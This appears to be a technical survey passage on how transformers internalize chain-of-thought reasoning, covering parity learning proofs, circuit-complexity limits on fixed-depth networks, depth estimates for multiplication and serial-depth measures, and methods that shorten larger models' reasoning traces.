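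Together, these choices mean that the network uses the visible steps only as labels, never to compute anything. In stage 1, the first layer reads only the input bits, and in stage 2, the second layer reads the input bits and the values the first layer computed. The gates also stop the first layer from writing anything above the lowest row, so after stage 1 the network has learned four of the seven steps, and it never goes through a phase where it can write out the whole chain.

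Hidden steps also remain in the input as blank tokens. The finished network for 16 secret bits reads 30 input bits and 15 blanks, and it stores the products in the blanks. It answers in one pass, but because the blanks remain, it resembles a model with filler tokens more than the models of Deng and colleagues, whose text gets shorter.

### One layer, one token at a time

Tsilivis and colleagues proved their parity theorem a month later, in June 2026, for a one-layer network. They write the bits as 0 and 1, and their chain of thought gives the running parity after each secret bit. If the secret positions are 2, 4 and 5 and the input is 1 1 0 0 1, the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the chain is 1, 1, 0.

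The network uses linear attention, which sums the inputs with trained weights and has no softmax. A fixed zigzag function σ, which is 0 at even numbers, 1 at odd numbers, and a straight line in between, turns the sum into a parity. Training starts with the full chain and deletes one token from the left in each phase. From the second phase on, the loss covers only the token directly after the input, so the network has to predict the running parity after one bit, then two, and so on.

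In the example, the weights for that prediction develop as follows.

| Phase | Target | Weights on the five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parity of bit 2 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | parity of bits 2 and 4 | 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 | parity of bits 2, 4 and 5 | 0, −1, 0, −1, −1 |

After phase 3 the total for 1 1 0 0 1 is −2, which is even, so the answer is 0.

Each phase adds one secret bit, and the proof shows that gradient descent finds it reliably. At the start of a phase, the network already has the previous running parity right, so the new target differs from its output only when the new bit is 1. Let v be the amount by which the total has moved since the start of the phase and p the value of the new bit. As long as v is within 1 of p, the zigzag makes the loss exactly ½(v − p)², the loss of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the new bit from all the input bits. The solution is a weight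 of 1 on the new bit and 0 on the rest. Most of the proof shows that v stays within 1 of p on every example after the first step, so training never crosses into another part of the zigzag, where it could get stuck.

With a batch of about n³ examples (times a logarithm) and a number of training steps proportional to n in each phase, with high probability the final network is correct on every possible input. The theorem also covers phase 1, after which the network can write the full chain correctly, one token at a time, for every input. The starting weights help with this, because they already make the network attend to the previous step.

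Tsilivis and colleagues ran an experiment with n = 20 and k = 9 without the rounding of weights that their proof uses at the end of each phase. The attention weights still settled on the secret positions.

### Which proof came first, and of what?

Both papers claim the first theoretical analysis of this kind, and neither cites the other.

| | Huang and colleagues | Tsilivis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
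| Layers | log₂ k | 1 |
| Attention | softmax, with a special mask | linear |
| Steps in the chain | k − 1 products in a tree | k running parities |
| Removal | one tree level per stage | one token per phase |
| Removed steps | become blank tokens | leave the text |
| Number of stages | log₂ k | k |
| Gradient steps per stage | 1 | proportional to n |
| Examples per stage | slightly more than n² | about n³, times a logarithm |
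| Fixed in advance | feedforward function, gates | feedforward function |

Huang and colleagues published first, and of the two proofs, only theirs covers several layers, where one layer has to build on what another has computed. But if internalization means that a network first writes its steps and later gives the same answer without them, only the theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues covers the whole process. It also matches the procedure of Deng and colleagues more closely, because the tokens are actually removed.

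The proof of the single-layer result depends heavily on parity being the same whatever the order of the bits, so it doesn't extend to tasks where order matters, such as tracking the arrangement of three objects.

In both proofs, the network learns to answer directly because the steps serve as a series of gradually harder labels. Even in the single-layer network, the position that learns to answer directly can see only the input bits, so it would learn the same weights if the written chain were not there to read. In real stepwise internalization, by contrast, GPT-2 reads the remaining steps when it writes the answer.

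An experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues covers that other use of the steps, though with an ordinary feedforward network instead of a transformer. The network got 25 input bits, plus 11 running parities over a secret set of 12 of those bits. Its target at every stage was the parity of all 12, with 10% of the labels flipped. Over 12 stages, they replaced the running parities with random bits, starting from the last one. The network learned to answer from the 25 bits alone, while the same amount of direct training failed. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked. All the network's weights were trainable, so this success did not depend on a function that already computed parity. The result comes from three random seeds, and neither theorem covers it.

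### From parity to language models

The theorems prove that written steps can lead training to a solution that it could not otherwise find efficiently, and that the network can keep this solution after the steps are removed. They are much less informative about when this will work in a language model.

The curriculum is one obstacle, because Log-ICoT relies on the steps of a parity problem forming a tree whose levels match the layers of the network. Most chains of thought have no such known structure, so Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model would need a rule of thumb for dividing them into stages. Dividing them in the wrong places could disrupt training. Multiplication training collapsed at 16 tokens per epoch, whereas the parity curriculum for 1,024 secret bits would hide 512 steps at once. Hiding that many is safe only because a single layer can compute them all in parallel.

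Another important difference is that in both proofs the relevant bits are in the same positions in every example, so attention doesn't have to depend on the content. Long multiplication is similar, because each digit of the answer always depends on the same digit positions. In a word problem, the positions of the relevant numbers vary, so the model has to use the text to find them. The weaker results of stepwise internalization on GSM8K are consistent with this difference being the cause, but don't prove it.

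Tsilivis and colleagues consider the feedforward module the main source of the counter networks' weakness on unusual inputs. Training never changes that module in either theorem, so neither theorem can show the weakness.

The hardness result doesn't necessarily apply to other tasks either. Multiplication looked impossible to learn from answers alone until researchers mixed in shorter problems, so a model's failure to learn a language task from answers alone isn't evidence of a barrier like the one for parity.

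Multiplication would be a natural place to test the tree curriculum on a real language model. Deng and colleagues tried a pairwise format that already forms a tree, but they removed its tokens at a steady rate. Nobody seems to have tried removing them one level at a time, although the tree for nine partial products has only four levels.

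## How twelve layers can replace 246 written tokens

The parity curriculum can hide many steps at once because one layer can compute them all in parallel. GPT-2 Small's 12 layers must do something similar to replace the 246 step tokens of a 9 × 9-digit multiplication. Theorists have proved that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve many step-by-step problems unless they write the steps down. But these proofs limit which functions a network can compute, and computing a product does not require the many sequential steps of long multiplication.

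### Circuits and their depth

Theorists state these limits in terms of circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs and sends the result to later gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence.

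The gates that matter most for transformers are threshold gates, which check whether at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1. AND over six inputs is the threshold "at least 6", and OR is "at least 1". Threshold gates can also check whether the number of ones is odd. With four inputs, the first round separately checks whether the count is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3. The second round uses AND to test for exactly 1 and for exactly 3, and the third combines those two results with OR. A longer input needs more gates but still only three rounds. The same method works for a mod-n counter.

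The table lists four classes of problems. In the first two, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the input.

| Class | What solves its problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | threshold circuits whose depth stays the same as n grows | parity, mod-n counters, integer multiplication |
| NC¹ | circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n | evaluating a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs |
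| L | a computer whose working memory grows like log n | checking whether a path connects two points of a network |
| P | a computer whose running time grows like a fixed power of n | evaluating any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most theorists expect them all to be different, but no one has proved even that TC⁰ differs from P. Claims that a problem in the lower rows is too hard for a single forward pass depend on that expectation.

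### What one pass can do, and what written steps add

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits, enough to point to any position in an input of length n. Attention adds up vectors from many positions, and threshold circuits can add any number of terms in a fixed depth. The feedforward module works on one position at a time, so each layer adds a fixed amount of depth, whatever the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any practical network uses. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

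How much written steps raise the limit depends on how many there are. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer with about log n written tokens stays within L, and they found no concrete problem where so few tokens help. A transformer can simulate any finite state machine with a number of tokens proportional to n, and can solve exactly the problems in P with polynomially many. The positive results assume small changes to the standard architecture, such as attention that cannot look at the current token.

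The construction makes the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token per step. The machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer doesn't have to copy out the tape, because it can add up the recorded movements to find the head's position and then look up what the machine last wrote there.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer run a constant number of times is still a constant-depth circuit. Only a chain that gets longer with the input can do more. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits reach on it. The theorem applies to any transformer, however it was trained.

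### The steps of long multiplication do not need each other

In the format that Deng and colleagues used, the steps for 3719 × 3349 include the running totals 182,231 and 1,297,931. The written procedure computes the second total from the first, but 182,231 is also 3719 × 49, and 1,297,931 is 3719 × 349. Every number in the steps is the product of the first factor and some part of the second. A network that can multiply could therefore write any of the step tokens from the question alone.

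This matters because another theorem by He and colleagues shows that if a shallow circuit can produce a model's whole chain of thought, that chain cannot raise the model's accuracy above the ceiling of the task. The 246 tokens can help a network learn multiplication and can make the calculation easier for a particular network, but multiplication is possible without them.

The product itself needs only a few rounds. In 8331 × 5015, the 16 digit products don't depend on each other, and neither do the seven column sums, which are 5, 16, 18, 48, 23, 15 and 40. Writing the last digit of each sum in its own column gives 538,865. Writing the tens digit one column further to the left gives 41,241,100. These two numbers add up to the product, 41,779,965.

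Only the last addition can have carries. A network doesn't have to work them out one column at a time, even in 999,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every column. Each column turns an incoming carry into an outgoing one by a fixed rule, so the row of columns is a small state machine whose state is the carry. The network can combine the machine's steps in pairs, as it can for other state machines.

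Suppose each round allows many small operations in parallel, each on two values. For 9 × 9 digits, the first round computes all 81 digit products. The longest column has nine of them, and adding them in pairs takes four rounds. The column sums have up to three digits, so adding the digits that land in the same column takes two more. Combining the carry rules of up to 17 lower columns takes five, and one last round gives the answer digit, for a total of 13 rounds. The table lists the totals for other lengths, counted the same way.

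| Digits per factor | Digit products | Tokens in the written steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 46 | 9 |
| 9 | 81 | 246 | 13 |
| 11 | 121 | 368 | 13 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,214 | 15 |

Going from 9 to 20 digits makes the written steps five times as long but adds only two rounds to the calculation. Too little depth is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-2 Small's failure on 11 × 11, which takes no more rounds than 9 × 9. The amount of parallel work grows with the number of digits, so the network could still be too narrow.

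A transformer needs fewer layers than this count of rounds suggests, because attention adds many terms at once. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads per layer. At each of the nine digits of the second factor, nine heads could each fetch one digit of the first, so one layer has enough heads to pair the digits for all 81 products. The 2-layer network that learned 4 × 4 multiplication works similarly, pairing digits in the first layer and summing in the second. No one seems to have checked whether the internalized GPT-2 does this at nine digits.

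### The answer digits as a scratchpad

The internalized network writes its answer one digit at a time, lowest first, so it has more than 12 layers of serial computation for most of the answer. By the time it produces the 18th and last digit of the product of two 9-digit numbers, it has made 18 passes through its 12 layers, for a total of 216 layers.

Formally, the theorem about answers without written steps doesn't cover multiplication, because the model reads its earlier answer digits as it produces the next one, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their set-up excludes models that read their own output. The number of passes isn't constant either, since the number of answer digits grows with the length of the factors. The limit does apply to each digit separately, given the digits before it.

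The earlier digits are also useful. To write the digit for column k, the network needs the carry from the column below, and the previous answer digit reveals most of what that carry depends on. Write s_k for the sum of the digit products in column k, c_k for the answer digit and r_k for the carry out of the column, as before. Then

c_(k−1) = (s_(k−1) + r_(k−2)) mod 10.

The network can read c_(k−1) in the text and compute s_(k−1). Together they give the last digit of r_(k−2). In a 9 × 9 problem no carry exceeds 80, so r_(k−2) lies between ⌊s_(k−2)/10⌋ and that number plus 8. Only one number in that range has the right last digit, so the network can work out the next digit from three column sums and one written digit, without following the carries up from the lowest column.

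In 8331 × 5015, for example, c₃ is 9 and s₃ is 48, so r₂ must end in 1. Since s₂ is 18, r₂ lies between 1 and 9, so it is 1. The running sum in column 3 is therefore 49, which carries 4. The running sum in column 4 is 23 + 4 = 27, so the network writes 7.

We don't know whether trained networks use this method. They don't need it, because the count of 13 rounds already includes the carries. Satariyan and colleagues trained a model that writes the highest digit first, so it cannot use the lower digits in this way, but it still got up to 89% on 4 × 4 multiplication. Counters give clearer evidence about a single pass, because their answer is one token.

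### Problems that fixed depth probably cannot solve

The best-known example is composing permutations of five objects. Each input rearranges the objects, and the task is to find their final order. *Learning through Internalization* tested a version with three objects, which has a fixed-depth solution. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object version is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

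The proof shows how a sequence of rearrangements can compute logic. Given two bits, x and y, and two rearrangements, α and β, the sequence applies α if x is 1, then β if y is 1, then undoes α if x is 1, then undoes β if y is 1. If either bit is 0, the steps cancel and the objects return to their starting order. If both bits are 1, the objects end up in a different order, provided that the order of applying α and β matters, so the four steps compute x AND y.

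With five objects, α and β can be chosen so that the result is the same kind of rearrangement as they are. That result can then serve as the α of another sequence, so ANDs can be nested inside ANDs as deeply as a formula requires. With three objects, the result is always a rotation. Two rotations of three objects give the same outcome in either order, so a second round of nesting always cancels out.

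*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve this problem with a number of written steps proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can compute the output of any circuit of polynomial size. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime at every length, even if its hidden states grow polynomially with the length. The proof translates logical formulas into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, x AND y becomes x × y, and NOT x becomes 1 − x.

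The shuffled equation chains of Lin and colleagues also belong on the hard side. Suppose one statement in a long chain adds 1, another subtracts the previous variable from 0, and the rest add 0. The answer is −1 if the subtraction comes after the addition and 1 if it comes before. To get the sign right, a network has to follow variable names through the text to find which of the two comes first in the chain. In general, this is as hard as any problem in L. When the statements are already in order, a simple state machine can evaluate the chain, and the computation fits in TC⁰. Lin and colleagues' chains had only a few steps, so the theory doesn't directly explain their results, but it predicts that the difference between ordered and shuffled chains will grow with length.

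He and colleagues tested the prediction on A₅, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. The ceiling for long inputs in this group is 1 in 60, no better than guessing. They trained small transformers, mostly with 4 layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after each input solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained to write fewer than one step per input failed. Without a chain, accuracy stayed high on short sequences and collapsed on longer ones, though networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

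No training method, including stepwise internalization, can get around this limit. Gradual removal has to fail on a long enough A₅ problem, because the finished network would have to solve it without written steps, which no network of its depth can do. Nobody seems to have run the method on this task, though doing so would show how close training gets to the limit.

Erasing a model's written reasoning is a weaker test when the best accuracy the network could reach without it is unknown. He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition-style math problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 points. The drop shows that these models rely on what they write, but not that the problems require writing. A model trained to write out long multiplication would also fail without its steps, even though GPT-2 Small,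 with the right weights, can multiply without them.

### Finite networks and short inputs

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when n is small. Precision is an example. Real networks use numbers with a fixed number of bits, which formally puts them in AC⁰, a class below TC⁰ that provably doesn't contain parity. But a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, and GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, so its inputs are far too short for the fixed precision to matter.

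Depth has a similar margin. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows like log n, where n is the input length, can recognise every regular language (any language a finite state machine can recognise) and can tell whether two points of a network are connected. In its experiments, the depth needed in training closely matched the theory. The base-2 logarithm of 246 is just under 8, so 12 layers could in principle be enough to combine 246 tokens in pairs, even if each token were a state of a small machine and depended on the one before. This pairwise method works only when the machine has few states. The running total of a long multiplication has far too many possible values, so multiplication needs the column method instead.

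The theory also doesn't establish that 12 layers are enough. Multiplication is in TC⁰, which means only that some fixed depth is enough for every length, and that depth could be more than 12 layers. The count of rounds is better evidence for a 12-layer network, but it doesn't account for how many numbers a hidden state can store.

A shallow solution is useful only if training also finds it, as parity and multiplication showed. Stepwise internalization helps a network learn functions it could already represent.

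In the parity proof of *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, blanks replace the removed steps. The paper cites earlier theory showing that such padding increases what a transformer can express, because the blanks serve as parallel scratch space. He and colleagues prove that filler tokens cannot lift accuracy above a task's ceiling. The two results are compatible because extra positions make the circuit larger but not deeper. Blanks may help a network with multiplication, where the parallel work is large, but they can't make it succeed on long A₅ problems.

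### Layers or width?

If a network no longer writes its steps, it has to compute them in its layers. The two parity proofs seem to conflict on how many layers this takes, since one uses log₂ k layers and the other, by Tsilivis and colleagues, needs only one. In their counter experiments, wide networks also did better than deep ones.

The results are compatible because different circuits can compute the same function. A network can multiply the bits in pairs over several layers, each computing a very simple function, or add them all in one layer that computes a more complicated function. With 16 bits, the total runs from 0 to 16, and the output has to switch between even and odd 16 times. For a mod-7 counter with 25 inputs, the total can reach 156, and the remainder drops back to 0 about 22 times as it rises. A shallow network can represent these functions easily if its feedforward module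 has hundreds or thousands of units.

The multi-layer proof also uses hand-set gates to impose the tree, so it shows that training can fill in a given tree, not that an ordinary network would develop one. The counter experiments are better evidence on that question because training could change all the weights. Multiplication is an intermediate case, with a tree only two layers deep and attention that combines many products at once.

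If no circuit of fixed depth can compose permutations of five objects, extra width cannot make up for missing layers as the sequences grow, and depth should matter more than it did for counters. This fits the result that A₅ networks lasted longer with more layers. Tsilivis and colleagues compared deep and wide networks only on counters, so their finding that width helps more may not apply to permutations.

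### How much serial work fits in one pass

Complexity classes don't measure how much serial computation a particular model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with opaque serial depth, the number of operations that must run one after another between one readable token and the next, where each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so most of a transformer's depth comes from the large sums in its matrix multiplications.

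Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is impractical, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, this bound ranges from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-weight model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight model. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds 20 operations.

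Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a general formula for a standard transformer:

L · (3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂(d/h)⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden-state vector, h the number of attention heads, m the width of the feedforward module and S the number of tokens read so far. GPT-2 Small has L = 12, d = 768, h = 12 and m = 3,072. After the 19 tokens of a 9 × 9 question, this gives 12 × (30 + 6 + 12 + 5 + 8) = 732 operations. Writing the 246 step tokens first would raise the total to about 190,000.

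The multiplication count gives 13 rounds, far fewer than 732, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Most of the 732 steps are additions inside matrix multiplications, which a network can't use for hundreds of separate reasoning steps. The 732 is only an upper bound for one pass. The A₅ experiments suggest that a trained network manages far fewer dependent steps, and that this count grows with the number of layers.

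This measure of depth depends on architecture, so internalization does not change it. Sheffield and colleagues reach this conclusion specifically about the 2024 method, which trains a model to do several reasoning steps in one forward pass. A model trained this way uses more of the serial computation it already had.

That capacity has grown slowly. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a capacity above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. OpenAI hasn't published the architectures, so outsiders can't check this.

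Depth can grow much faster in architectures that pass vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analyses a Google model that revises many tokens over a series of rounds, passing vectors as well as tokens from each round to the next. The bound on the model's depth is 608,016 if these intermediate states count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. That figure comes from an automatic calculator that overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28%, so it is consistent with the limit of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues report.

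## Larger models trained to shorten or drop their reasoning

Mistral 7B is the largest model that Deng and colleagues trained to drop its written steps, which were a clean list of equations. Developers of larger chat and reasoning models also want shorter outputs, but these models write much looser text. When such a model learns to write less and stays accurate, it may have internalized some of the steps. It may also have been writing a lot that it did not need.

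### Fine-tuning on the answers of slower procedures

System 2 distillation, a method from 2024, fine-tunes a model on answers that the same model reached by a slower procedure. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is quick, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The developers used Llama 2 70B Chat, which has ten times as many weights as Mistral 7B. The model first answered a set of questions using the slower procedure, which could involve several prompts and a lot of intermediate text. The developers discarded that text and kept only the answers that passed a consistency check, such as winning a majority among eight attempts. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers directly.

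The model therefore never trains on reasoning steps. This matches standard fine-tuning in the small-model experiments, except that the answers come from the model's own reasoning instead of an answer key.

Three of the four slow procedures distilled well. One of them, Rephrase and Respond, has the model reword a question before answering it. On a task that asks the model to join the last letters of several words ("Edgar Bob" gives "rb"), Llama scored 30.0% answering directly, 44.5% with the slow procedure and 98.0% after distillation. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, the scores in the same order were 56.1%, 77.2% and 75.7%.

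The last-letter gain can't be mainly internalized reasoning, because the slow procedure was wrong more than half the time. The fine-tuning consisted of three weight updates on at most 200 questions. Llama could probably join letters already and mostly learned what kind of answer was expected. In a control, the developers fine-tuned it on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it still reached 69.5% accuracy.

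The coin questions are a better candidate. They are the mod-2 counter in everyday language, and fine-tuning on direct answers did not improve performance on them. But adding a short explanation to the prompt, such as "Flip means reverse", raised the original model's score to 66.8%, so some of the gap again came from how the model interpreted the question.

The second procedure, System 2 Attention, rewrites a question to remove biased or irrelevant material before answering it. The distilled model handled biased questions about as well as the full procedure, using fewer tokens.

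The third, Branch-Solve-Merge, compares two chatbot answers by listing criteria, scoring both answers on each, and merging the scores. The distilled model gives its verdict in four tokens. On MT-bench, a set of conversations in eight subject areas, it agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did in every area, by 3 to 15 points. The criteria don't depend on one another, so a single pass could in principle weigh them in parallel. Cleaner training data may also explain part of the gain, because the developers discarded every comparison whose verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

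The exception was ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K, where the distilled model did poorly under every sampling setting the developers tried. They had the model write ten solutions to each training problem and fine-tuned it on the majority answers, a set of 7,461 question-answer pairs. They concluded that some tasks, including complex mathematics, are hard to distill this way.

This failure is weak evidence about what a 70-billion-weight model could internalize. The model trained on majority answers, only 56.8% of which were correct. Deng and colleagues closed only part of the gap to written reasoning on GSM8K, even with about 50 times as many problems and with supervised steps.

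### Teaching a model to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) shortened the reasoning instead of removing it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) on three synthetic tasks: solving equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

Each training question first came with its full solution and an instruction to solve it in the number of steps in that solution. The researchers then asked the model to solve the same questions in one or two fewer steps. They kept the solutions with the requested length and the correct answer, mixed them with the full solutions and trained again. They repeated this cycle five times. After each round, they also trained a model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use, and the results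 below come from these models.

At first, Llama could shorten its equation solutions on request, but its answers were right only 8.1% of the time with one step fewer and 2.8% with two fewer. These few correct solutions were enough to start the cycle, and the success rate eventually passed 90%. On the other two tasks, the models did not use fewer steps when asked until Liu and colleagues added some hand-made shortened solutions.

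The table compares models trained only on full solutions with models from the fifth round. The first two results columns cover problems like those in training. The "harder" and "hardest" problems are longer than any in training. For addition, the training numbers had up to three digits, while both numbers in the hardest problems had four to seven digits.

| Model and task | Steps written | Accuracy | Accuracy, harder | Accuracy, hardest |
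|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, equations | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Llama 2, addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Llama 2, turns | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, equations | 3.19 → 2.75 | 99.6% → 99.9% | 98.0% → 99.0% | 4.1% → 11.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, addition | 2.86 → 2.08 | 99.9% → 99.9% | 35.9% → 46.6% | 5.4% → 15.0% |
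| Phi-3-mini, turns | 7.01 → 6.12 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 91.5% → 93.7% | 62.7% → 73.9% |

Addition gives the clearest sign that some of the work moved into the network. A full solution adds one column of digits per step. The later Llama models added several columns in a single step, and these larger steps became more accurate over the rounds. For 437 + 285, the full solution starts with 7 + 5 = 12 and carries the 1 into the next column. A model that starts with 37 + 85 = 122 doesn't write that carry, so it has to compute the carry in its hidden states. This is internalization on a small scale, since the model still writes most of the calculation.

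The larger models mostly improved on longer problems, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues' counter networks became more fragile as training removed their steps. This could be because the larger models' training data always included full solutions, and because these models could still write more steps for longer problems after training. Mixed chain lengths also made the counter networks less fragile, as long as they wrote out every state.

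The gains do not come from longer training alone. When Liu and colleagues trained on the original data for extra epochs to match the number of updates, accuracy on longer problems often fell. The evidence is less certain for the hardest equations. In that control experiment, the fifth-round model got 14.3% of them right, compared with 4.5% and 2.4% for the models trained for extra epochs, but the main results for Llama show almost no difference.

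In a longer run on equations, Phi-3-mini could skip up to four steps over nine rounds. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose above 18%, while the number of steps it wrote fell and then levelled off. The method keeps only shortened solutions that are correct, so the model can't learn to skip more steps than it can already sometimes do without writing them out.

### Why a reasoning model might write less

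Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to write a long text before they answer. Such a text is called a trace. One simple way to get shorter traces is to subtract a penalty for length. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs λ, training maximizes

P(correct) − λ · (average number of tokens).

With λ = 0.001, dropping 100 tokens raises the reward as long as accuracy falls by less than 10 percentage points. The formula doesn't distinguish between useless text and a step the network has learned to do internally. Useless text should go first, because dropping it doesn't lower accuracy. After that, dropping any step the network can learn to do in its hidden states still raises the reward, so a length penalty could act as a removal schedule without fixed stages.

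Developers can also shorten a model's traces by training it on shorter ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-weight model whose first stage of reinforcement learning produced very long traces with redundant steps and circular logic. Its developers took the shortest correct trace for each question, had the model remove any parts it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result.

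The second filter directly targets redundant text. The first could also select for internalization, because the shortest correct trace may skip a calculation the model can do without writing it out. Liu and colleagues taught their models to skip steps in the same way, except that they asked for the shorter solutions.

### Shorter answers after self-distillation

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* notes in its appendix that larger models' reasoning traces shorten substantially after self-distillation, and suggests that "a similar internalization mechanism may be at play". The paper proposes this as a topic for future research and does not test it.

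It refers to the work of Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, SDPO, starts with the model's own attempt at a question. The same model then rereads the attempt with feedback in its input, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt, and assigns new probabilities to every token. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards these new ones. With x for the question, y for the attempt and f for the feedback, the loss is

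Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where π gives the probabilities for the next token, y_<t is the attempt up to token t, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more probable. On science questions and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and more accurate. The largest difference was on chemistry questions with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO's answers were 11 times shorter and its accuracy reached 80%, compared with about 57% for GRPO.

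These ratios compare two trained models, and reinforcement learning can make traces much longer, as it did for *Ring-Zero*. They therefore don't show that SDPO's answers became shorter than the starting model's, which the internalization reading requires. Another problem with the chemistry result is that Olmo scored 22.8% on the four-option questions before training, which is no better than guessing. It may have failed partly by not following the answer format, but it probably had little working chemical reasoning to internalize, and most of the gain must be new learning.

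Hübotter and colleagues attribute the difference to less "superficial" reasoning, and one of their examples supports this. The question is how a molecule divides between octanol and water. GRPO's answer takes 5,549 tokens, includes "Wait" 25 times, repeats one calculation four times and ends with the wrong option. SDPO's answer takes 764 tokens. After some general remarks about the molecule, it gives a typical range of 2.0 to 3.0 and picks 2.61, the only option within that range. Much of GRPO's answer was clearly useless. But SDPO's answer doesn't show where the range comes from, so the model either recalled it or estimated it in its hidden states.

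The short answers may have a simpler explanation in the training set-up. The teacher is often shown a correct solution first, so it has no need to express doubt or try alternatives, and the student learns to write the same way. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this kind of training suppressed words such as "wait" and "perhaps" and made models worse at correcting their own mistakes. A trace can therefore also get shorter by losing useful text.

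Experiments by Adhinarta and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained with SDPO are recalling solutions. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same coding problems, with different test cases for each program. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems. Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO gained 18.4 points on new test cases for its training problems but lost 2.5 points on new problems, while training with GRPO gained 3.7 points on the new problems. A model that remembers a solution can write it down with little reasoning and without doing the steps internally.

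The length comparison comes from the science and tool-use tasks, where recall of individual problems is a less likely explanation. SDPO improved on unseen science questions from the subject it trained on, but its average accuracy on the other subjects and on tool use fell by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO's rose slightly. Adhinarta and colleagues also point out that a model can answer these tasks directly, by choosing among four options or writing a short command, so long reasoning may never have been necessary.

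### Testing for redundancy or internalization

The most direct test is to measure the model's accuracy without a reasoning trace, before and after the training that shortened its traces. If training only removed redundant text, this accuracy should stay about the same. If it moved some of the computation into the hidden states, this accuracy should rise.

Results from cutting the trace off partway are easier to misread. Suppose a word problem needs five equations of 10 tokens each, and the original model writes 20 tokens of hesitation after each one. After 50 tokens, the original model has written two equations. A model that has only stopped hesitating has written all five, so it will score much higher at that cut-off even though it does no more work internally. A fair comparison has to cut both traces after the same equation.

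Another test is to give the original model the trained model's short trace, cut off just before the answer, and let it finish. If the original model does as well as the trained one, the trace still contained everything necessary. If only the trained model can finish correctly, it probably does some of the missing work internally. But the original model might also fail because the trace's style is unfamiliar, so this test works best alongside the first.

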